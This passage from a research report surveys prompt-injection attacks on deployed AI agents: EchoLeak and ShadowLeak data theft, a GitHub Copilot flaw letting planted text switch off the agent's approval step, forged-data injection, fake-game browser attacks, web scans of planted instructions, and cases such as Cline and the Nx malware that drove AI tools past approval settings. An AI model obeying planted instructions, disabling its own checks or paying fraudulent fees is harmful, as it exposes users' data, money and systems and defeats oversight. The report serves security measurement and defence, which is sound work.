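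A count of CVEs misses some flaws that researchers have demonstrated in real products, because not every flaw in an agent gets a CVE number. The numbers are most useful when customers have to install a fix, but companies can fix online services themselves. In its advisory for EchoLeak, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it had issued the number for transparency. The researcher Aonan Guan got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to leak login credentials. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, all three companies paid a bounty but none issued a CVE or a public advisory.

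### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that this search could bring up an email from a stranger and that Copilot would follow instructions planted in it. If an employee asked about a topic the email covered, Copilot could collect confidential information and send it to the attacker's server, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

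*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which the model was only one of several parts that failed. A classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed those in an email, and the model obeyed them. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers then missed one, and a browser rule meant to block requests to unknown servers had a gap. The filter and the browser rule are ordinary web software. If the filter had worked, this attack would not have got the data out, even though the model would have been just as easy to fool.

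According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the vulnerability in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public announcement came on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponizing a prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production, but only Aim's researchers are known to have done this. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*.

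Similar attacks preceded EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that Microsoft learned of in February 2024 and fixed that July. That attack also used an email to make Copilot gather private data, but the data left only if the victim clicked a link. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

It is less clear how exposed customers were. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's FAQ says companies could set Copilot to ignore outside emails. If the FAQ is right, two companies using the same model and safeguards could have had very different exposure, and no attack success rate would have shown the difference.

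A lack of known thefts is also weaker evidence that a flaw went unexploited when the victim may have no record of a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI learned of it in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have had no record of the theft, and the best place to look would have been OpenAI's own logs.

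### A coding agent that could change its own permissions

GitHub Copilot's agent normally asks the programmer for approval before running a command. In 2025 it could edit files in the project without asking, including a file that controlled whether it needed approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that planted text could make the agent switch off the approval step and then run the attacker's commands. One demonstration only opened the calculator, but another made Copilot download malware and connect the computer to a server that could control it remotely.

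The model failed by following the planted text, but the software also let the agent change its own permissions, which made even an unreliable attack dangerous. Removing that ability would have made the attack much less harmful even if the model had obeyed every time. Embrace The Red also tried a version with invisible text, which models often refused to follow, but it still worked several times. That version might have had a low success rate in a laboratory test, but one success is enough to prove a vulnerability.

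Embrace The Red reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on August 12. Microsoft was already tracking it, and at least two other researchers had found it independently. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) shows that Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited and rated future exploitation as "less likely".

The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes the flaw as a command injection and does not mention prompt injection, so a count of prompt injection flaws based on searching the catalogue for that phrase would miss it.

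### Agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates data that the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of a comment's author. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to apply only fixes suggested by a project's maintainers. A stranger can format a comment so that the model reads part of it as a separate comment from a maintainer. The agent then runs the stranger's command while still doing the task the programmer gave it.

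Choi and colleagues class this as a form of indirect prompt injection, although it doesn't fit the usual definition because the model treats the text as trusted data rather than as an instruction. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* points out that it has no CVE number because many products share the weakness.

The attack worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and on three agents that can browse the web: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. On a shopping site, a hostile review could make a web agent press "Buy Now" when it was trying to open more reviews. The products asked for the user's approval, but this gave little protection because Claude in Chrome's message didn't identify the button and the coding agents showed users an explanation based on the forged data. The attack on web agents failed against OpenAI's Atlas, which labels the buttons on a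 page with random codes that an attacker can't predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi and colleagues describe demonstrations but no thefts by criminals.

Choi and colleagues also measured the attack on AgentDojo, so we can compare it directly with ordinary injections. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2, the benchmark's 935 existing attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time (about two successes). They then wrote 108 attacks with forged data, and 53 of those (49.1%) succeeded with the same model and mock tools. The 0.2% was a fair measure of resistance to the benchmark's planted instructions, but it did not measure resistance to forged data. Pooling all 1,043 attacks would give a success rate of 5.3%, which depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote.

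Defences built for planted instructions often missed the forged data. One classifier flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks and none of the 108 new ones. The table shows other results for the GPT-5.2 agent.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
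| CaMeL in its strictest mode, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Progent's developers had measured success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. The tests differ in other ways too, but a defence can do well against the attacks its developers anticipated and much worse against a kind they hadn't considered.

The ranking of models also carried over only in part. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues asked models simple questions about data that contained forged entries. With web page data, the forgery fooled GPT-5.2 every time and Claude Opus 4.5 33.3% of the time, so Opus 4.5 was again the more robust. With data in JSON, a common format for tool results, the rates were 41.8% for GPT-5.2 and 34.3% for Opus 4.5. Attackers in Gray Swan's contest had succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5, and that result alone would probably have led someone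 to expect a much lower figure.

### Browser agents in July 2026

Attackers can exploit some flaws in AI products without fooling the model. Constantin describes one that the security company Manifold found in the Claude for Chrome extension. The extension never checked that a person had made a click, so any other extension in the user's browser could forge one and start one of its nine built-in tasks. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. An attacker would first have to get a hostile extension onto the victim's computer, which is harder than putting text on a web page.

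The same month, the security company LayerX disclosed an attack that does target the model. A web page presents a game that the agent can win only by breaking its safety rules, and an agent that plays can leak the user's data. *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper, 2026) reports that the attack worked on six products, including Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Chrome plugin. Only Atlas had a fix when the article appeared. The user has to ask the agent to play the game, so most ordinary browsing wouldn't trigger the attack.

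*PleaseFix* (Callahan, 2026) reports that in August the security company Zenity showed that hidden instructions could hijack five browser agents, and that some of the companies that make these agents declined to patch the problem. Whether a demonstration leads to a fix or a CVE therefore depends partly on the company's policy.

### Whether laboratory tests had covered these flaws

The table compares the disclosed flaws with tests from the same period. The comparisons are loose because the disclosures concern whole products, while most of the attack success rates are for models in test environments.

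| Flaw | What failed | Coverage in earlier tests | Laboratory rate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Model, classifier and web software | Partial: AgentDojo had hostile emails but no chat window that could leak data | 47.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo |
| GitHub Copilot's permissions | Model and product design | None in AgentDojo, which has no coding agent | No close match |
| Agent data injection | Model's reading of data, and how software presents that data | Not in AgentDojo until Choi and colleagues added it | 0.2% for GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's existing attacks |
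| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Software only | Outside prompt injection tests | 0% to 1.2% for four Claude models with safeguards |
| Fake game | Model | Browser tests include hostile pages, though not necessarily games | 0% to 1.2% for the same models |

EchoLeak is consistent with the laboratory evidence. According to Ravia, Copilot ran on GPT-4, and attacks on the related GPT-4o had succeeded almost half the time on AgentDojo. That result was good reason to expect that a model of this kind would follow instructions in a hostile email. It was not evidence that Copilot's filters would also fail, because AgentDojo didn't include them.

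The forged click is also consistent with Anthropic's low attack success rates in the browser. Those rates measure how often hostile text misleads the agent. Here the agent carried out a legitimate task for an attacker, which could have happened even if the model resisted every injection.

LayerX's fake game comes closest to contradicting a published rate. In June 2026 Anthropic reported no successes in 1,290 attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 with browser safeguards on, and a few weeks later LayerX had an attack that worked on Anthropic's plugin. But those attempts covered only 129 scenarios so, as with Opus 5's perfect score, the test could have missed a weakness in about 2% of such scenarios, which a persistent researcher might find. We can't tell whether the two results conflict without knowing which Claude model LayerX attacked, which safeguards were on and how many versions of the game it tried.

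Agent data injection is harder to classify. AgentDojo's fixed attacks did not include it, but an automated adaptive attacker like Shade could in principle discover forged-data attacks by trial and error. In Anthropic's June tests of Sonnet 5 in coding scenarios with safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts. Choi and colleagues published their attack on Claude Code in July. Either Shade's attacks differed in kind or the coding scenarios gave forged data little chance to work. Running Choi and colleagues' attacks on the same scenarios would help show which explanation is right.

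Companies add disclosed attacks to their later tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google reproduces and catalogues each new attack, whether it comes from its own red team, a bounty report or a public disclosure. A model then generates variants. Google uses some variants to train its defences and others to test them, running the attacks on products such as Gmail with and without each defence. This is a good way to check that a fix covers more than one wording. But the test attacks are similar to the training attacks, so a low success rate for them is weak evidence of how well the defences will stop a newly invented attack.

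### What bounty programmes pay for

Bounty rules affect which flaws researchers look for. When Google began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who types it, that staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks.

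Google opened a separate AI bug bounty programme in October 2025 that focuses on the consequences of an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as exclusions, but heise's *Google* explains that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account or a connected product, such as a calendar entry that makes the assistant open someone's smart shutters. An injection that only makes the assistant produce nonsense earns no reward. This rule is similar to WASP's stricter measure, which counts only completed attacks.

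Payments vary widely. Google's top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Guan received $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub for reporting the leaked credentials. Google's average payment also depended on how it collected the reports. The figures below come from Google (2025) and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The averages are approximate because Google gives only minimums for most of these figures.

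| How Google collected the reports | Reports | Total paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI bounty, first year | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | $370 |
| Live hacking event on language model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | $2,500 |
| Live AI hacking event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | $5,700 |

The average in Tokyo was about 15 times the average for the open bounty. Google invites selected researchers to its live events and lets them attack features before release, so these researchers probably find more serious flaws than the general public does. The difference between the averages therefore doesn't measure a change in the security of Google's AI.

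The number of reports filed can also be very different from the number that are valid. Google described the Tokyo reports as "filed", while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* called them valid. In the open bounty's first year, only about one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Brown and Jaycox say is similar to the rate across Google's bounties as a whole.

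Bounty reports probably underrepresent attacks that work only occasionally. Brown and Jaycox write that when staff can't reproduce an attack, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, someone who tries the attack 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and someone who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance. A criminal who could send the same message to 10,000 agents would expect about 100 successes. Laboratory tests with many attempts are good at measuring such attacks.

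### Why report counts are not rates

Calculating an attack success rate requires the number of failed attempts, which researchers seldom include in a bounty report. Suppose researchers spend 1,000 hours on one agent and report 20 valid flaws, then spend 50 hours on another and report five. The first agent has four times as many reported flaws, but researchers found flaws in the second five times as fast. A company that raises its rewards may well receive more reports even if its product has become safer. Gray Swan's live bounty avoided part of this problem by recording failed attempts.

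Several reports can describe the same flaw, so the number of reports can exceed the number of flaws. At least three parties found GitHub Copilot's permissions flaw. Under a rule like Google's, which pays only the first reporter, three reports of it would have earned one payment.

An exploitation rate would also require the exposure and the number of victims, and a researcher who attacks a test account learns neither.

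### What it means that nobody exploited a flaw

Microsoft has disclosed more flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot since EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) describes one from March 2026 that could leak information through planted commands, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another. Microsoft marked both as not exploited. With EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw, that makes five disclosed vulnerabilities with no known exploitation.

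With a sample of only five flaws, zero exploited would be consistent with attackers exploiting as many as 45% of all flaws in agents (95% confidence), even if the five had been selected at random. The sample also isn't random. Researchers found these flaws and companies fixed them, in several cases before any details were public, so criminals had little chance to use them. A flaw that a criminal found first might have become public as an incident instead.

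Tools that predict exploitation of ordinary software don't work well for hosted agents. In November 2026, EPSS still gave EchoLeak a 7% chance of exploitation within 30 days, although Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers 18 months before, leaving no unpatched copies to attack. Criminals could still adapt the attack to other products. Aim Security warned that similar attacks might work on other AI applications, which the Copilot fix doesn't protect.

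## Measurements of malicious instructions already on the web

To learn whether criminals have started using attacks like EchoLeak, researchers have to look for planted instructions outside the laboratory. Public web pages are the easiest place to look because anyone can download them in bulk. Researchers who did this in 2026 found thousands of instructions aimed at AI systems, but very few designed to steal anything.

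### Eight pages in a million

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and looked for exact matches.

Two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, handling similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends with a page) because such phrases have no ordinary use there. More than half of all matches were not injections, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

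The injections appear on about 8 pages per million. They are concentrated on only 285 hosts, because a site owner who adds one header can put the same instruction on thousands of pages.

This figure is only a rough guide to exposure on the open web, because agents don't choose pages at random. If an agent did read 50 random pages for each task, it would come across one of these injections in about one task in 2,500. Real exposure may be lower, because injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, which agents probably visit most. But an attacker can raise exposure by getting a page to the top of the search results.

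### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. Grouping those with nearly the same wording gave 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the injections. The most common template, an instruction to the AI to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own pages. Another 20% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and about 1% were in comments and similar posts.

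| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a page, product or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because an injection can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to scrapers (programs that copy websites in bulk) may see it as self-defence. The disruptive group also includes 157 injections that try to trigger commands, such as those that delete files or databases.

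Attempts to steal data make up less than 0.1% of the total. They appeared on ten pages, which would be one page in 120 million even if all ten came from Common Crawl. None of the six purposes covers fraudulent payments.

Many of the injections are old. Of the Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. This figure can't be used to judge whether injections are becoming more common, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed the injections before October 2025.

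### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarize the original page, which they supplied in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They checked each of the 5,200 runs by hand to see whether the model had followed the injection.

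| Models | Runs | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 16.2% |
| Five medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 14.2% |
| Three large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 12.0% |
| Two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 3.9% |

Models followed the injection most often when the page was given as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Small models had the highest rate in the study, at 8.0% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. HTML contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes them. A developer who converts pages to plain text to shorten the input may therefore make an agent more likely to follow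 injections.

Failed runs lowered some of the rates. HTML pages and raw responses were often too long for a model to process, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in an error, which counted as not following the injection. Excluding the failed runs would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The true rate could be somewhat higher than that, because the small models were the easiest to fool and the most likely to fail.

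The models only summarised pages. Following an injection could mean switching to German, for example, and nobody tested whether a model would make a payment or delete a file. A complete agent might refuse a dangerous action or have safeguards that block it, but a longer task could also give an attack more chances to work. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could be more or less susceptible than summarising.

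The researchers removed duplicates before choosing the 100 injections, so common wordings carry much less weight in the test than they do on the web. The 0.6% figure is therefore not the chance that a closed model will follow an injection it comes across on the web. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning to the user does not prove that an attack failed.

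### Google's repeated scans

Google reported similar results in April 2026, also from Common Crawl. It searched for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to judge what each suspicious passage was meant to do and whether the passage fitted the page, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

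Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and the one it described was a website author's experiment. Other pages told AI assistants to delete everything on the user's computer, but Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use on these pages of the data theft attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. Similarly, most software flaws with public exploit code go unused.

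Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also too short to establish a trend.

Google still expects these attacks to grow. It says attackers used to find them difficult, and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attack had fooled them. Evtimov and colleagues called this unreliability "security by incompetence". Agents are now more capable, and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

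### Pages that try to take money

Security companies look specifically for dangerous pages, so they see a different mix. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described the team's own detections. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to make an AI produce irrelevant output, but 14.2% were meant to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised payments.

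Unit 42 grades these attacks by what the attacker wants, because defenders can rarely see which ones succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. The most elaborate example was a fraudulent advertisement for military glasses, on a page containing 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

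*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes injections found on live sites by searching for a few common phrases. One page contains instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contains a request for a secret API key (a password that programs use), but also an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the answer to a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of a game. A third contains a request for a poem about corn. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but presents only text from web pages and no example of an agent acting on it.

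The companies' findings also overlap. The $5,000 page appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists, and a site that pushes agents to buy running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Adding up the companies' totals would count some attackers twice.

Zscaler published the most detail about a working fraud. In one of the two campaigns it identified, a site posed as documentation for a programming library and used search engine tricks to attract coding agents. Hidden text presented paying a $3 licence fee as the routine way to fix an error. The attacker had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the genuine one.

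Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models paid the fee. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when the official one was also visible. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Four of the 26 models paid. This is a share of models, so it shouldn't be compared with a share of attempts. Zscaler's results show only that the attack could work on an agent like the one it built, though the company called them evidence of "measurable real-world impact".

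### Counting attempts as losses

Zscaler did not identify any real user whose agent had paid. The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the fee, and Zscaler suggested that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The site also asked human visitors to pay. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, noted that such pages deceive people too, so even a payment of the exact fee wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

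The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. It is an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and it classifies the harm as "realized, not just potential". The original research documents an attempt and a sandbox test, so anyone counting the monitor's entries would record a theft that the research does not document.

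### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are also selling tools for these attacks. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint described advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. A criminal who earned $3 from each agent, like the one behind the fake library, would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. Some of the advertised examples are attempts to steal a company's financial files, which could earn far more.

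The tools may not work well. One of the PDFs stores its instruction in a part of the file that an agent might never process. Proofpoint considers the methods experimental, and its researchers had not seen criminals use them at scale. They speculate that most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking agents while tricking people still works well, which fits the economic argument about why workable attacks go unused. In November, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had still not established wide exploitation.

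The advertisements are still a warning that people who don't know how to write an injection might attack next, by buying from someone who does. Sellers also have a reason to improve the product when customers complain that it fails.

### What web scans cannot see

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or ask not to be crawled, so it excludes most social media, where Google says people have also observed injections. Web scans also miss emails, calendars and private documents, where EchoLeak worked and where most of the advertised tools would be used. Only email providers could measure injections there.

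A website can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. An attacker who does this can hide the injection from Common Crawl while still reaching the intended victims.

Searching for known phrases creates a different problem, because the results partly depend on which phrases are chosen. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections openly tell the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were instructions of that kind. Google's impression that attackers are unsophisticated comes from a similar search. A phrase search can miss injections in images, in other languages or in unusual wording. It would probably also miss the forged data that Choi and colleagues used, which contains no obvious instruction. Zscaler's payment scam relied on presenting the fee as a normal step, which is harder to search for than an order to ignore previous instructions.

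For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The share of serious attacks is more uncertain than the total, because a competent thief has more reason than a blogger playing a prank to avoid familiar phrases.

### How the attacks compare with laboratory attacks

The injections on the web mostly have different goals from those in laboratory tests. AgentDojo's attacks aim to obtain things like security codes and bank transfers, while most of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection are instructions to produce nonsense or to leave. A model that obeys such an instruction may spoil a user's summary without giving the injection's author anything valuable.

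About 51% of these injections are in HTTP headers, which an agent doesn't see if it reads only a page's text. A benchmark in which the agent always reads the attack would therefore overstate how often these injections take effect, even if it used their exact wording.

The injections found on the web so far are closer in strength to older fixed attack sets than to adaptive attacks. Most are static text written once for any AI that reads it. AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.2, and the injections from the web succeeded 0.6% of the time against the two closed models. The tasks were too different for the similarity to mean much, but both rates are far below the 34% to 99% of scenarios that Google's team of attacking agents eventually broke. For now, fixed attacks are a better starting point than adaptive ones for forecasting the effect of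 a typical injection on the open web.

That would be a mistake for a page like the fake library, whose instruction was closely related to what the user wanted. A programmer's agent was trying to get a library to work, and paying the fee appeared to solve the problem. StakeBench's results suggest that a benchmark made up of goals unrelated to the user's task would probably underestimate this kind of fraud.

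Zscaler's test also gives some support to laboratory rankings. Two of the four models that paid, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest attempt-level attack success rates in Gray Swan's two large contests of 2025. The contestants' attacks were unrelated to Zscaler's page, so some of the models' weakness seems to have carried over to a real criminal's attack. However, the test covered only one page and one agent, and older models tend to be easier to fool in general.

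Khodayari and colleagues have published the text of the injections they collected, without the web addresses. Testers could now make a better comparison by running these injections and the usual laboratory attacks on complete agents with tools and safeguards.

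## Case reports of agents exploited in the real world

Case reports describe attacks on real products or real people's computers, whereas web scans find hostile text but rarely identify its victims. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have detailed accounts, mostly written by the companies attacked or the researchers who investigated. All five involve either coding tools or OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The attackers had real targets in every case, but in one the agent never received their instructions, and in another a security product stopped the agent before it did any harm.

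### An issue title and a stolen release

Cline is a coding agent that had passed five million installs by early 2026. In December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue and that the sorting agent could run shell commands. The agent's software also copied each issue's title into the prompt, so the prompt contained text written by strangers as well as the developers' instructions.

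In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding this flaw and testing it on a copy of the project. Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The sorting agent had no permission to change Cline's code. But it shared stored files with a nightly job that held the credentials for publishing new versions, so an attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with that job.

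Khan reported the flaw on January 1, got no answer, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it after about eight hours and found that nobody had taken user data. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, though some may have been automated.

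The attacker probably got the token through the sorting agent, but the evidence is circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based partly on public GitHub records, shows that one account had opened and closed several test issues by January 31. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, and on February 10 received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials. Khan considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

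Gray Swan's contestants had succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts against the same model, but that rate includes failed drafts, while Khan was repeating a finished attack. Khan's planted request also looked like a routine step in the agent's job and was in the prompt itself, where genuine instructions normally appear. Anyone relying on the 0.5% figure would have trusted Cline's agent far too much.

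The GitHub records also show that the attacker opened at most 86 public test issues, since their numbers fall between 8905 and 8990. That is fewer than half the attempts that Gray Swan's contestants needed per success. The attacker may have practised on a private copy first, as Khan did, and those attempts would not appear in any public record.

### Malware that used its victims' AI tools

The Nx attack of August 2025 did much more damage. It also led to a rare measurement of attack success rate on real victims' machines.

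Nx, a tool for building software, has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) describes how attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow, stole a publishing token and released tampered versions. The tampered packages contained ordinary malware that collected credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

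The malware also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. When it found one, it started the tool with settings meant to skip the approval steps and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. The malware sent the prompt as if it were the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The agent had no other task, so the model's main protection was its training to refuse harmful requests.

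GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, examined the stolen data and found that the malware had targeted an AI tool on 366 machines. The tool wrote the requested list on 95 of them (26%). Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains many of the failures. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default limits on folder access stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Some tools had run out of credit or weren't set up properly. Many others searched only Nx's folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

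Laboratory tests usually give the agent a working account and access to something worth stealing, so they would leave out several of these failures and overstate how often the attack works on victims' machines.

The AI tools also contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the tools' help, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so the tools account for at most about 5% of the stolen secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub credentials to make private repositories public, at least 6,700 by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's. Listing Nx as an AI incident and counting all of this damage would greatly exaggerate the harm from exploiting agents.

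### Repeating the Nx attack in a laboratory

The Nx attackers rewrote their request to the AI tools three times and released the last version about two hours after the first. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty ran all four versions on one Mac.

The first version always worked on Gemini and never on Claude. The second always worked on Claude and about half the time on Gemini. The third never worked on Gemini and worked in two of ten runs on Claude. A tester who tried only one of the first two versions could have concluded that either model was much safer, depending on the version. The 26% from victims' machines averages over all the tools, versions and set-ups the malware encountered, so there is no reason to expect a single laboratory result to match it.

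McCarty's results also conflict with the field data on the second version, which claimed a legitimate purpose. Wiz found that this claim led to refusals on victims' machines, but Claude complied every time in McCarty's test. McCarty made only a few runs on one computer, and such a small test can easily miss refusals that happen only some of the time.

The rewriting is evidence that some criminals adapt their attacks, though not very skilfully. McCarty thinks these attackers were experimenting on their victims, because a quick trial would have shown that the third version failed on Gemini. They also lacked the fast feedback that automated attackers get in laboratory tests.

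### Two attacks that stopped short

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token with too many permissions let the attacker add code to the project, and that Amazon's release process automatically included it. The code was meant to make the Amazon Q agent wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025).

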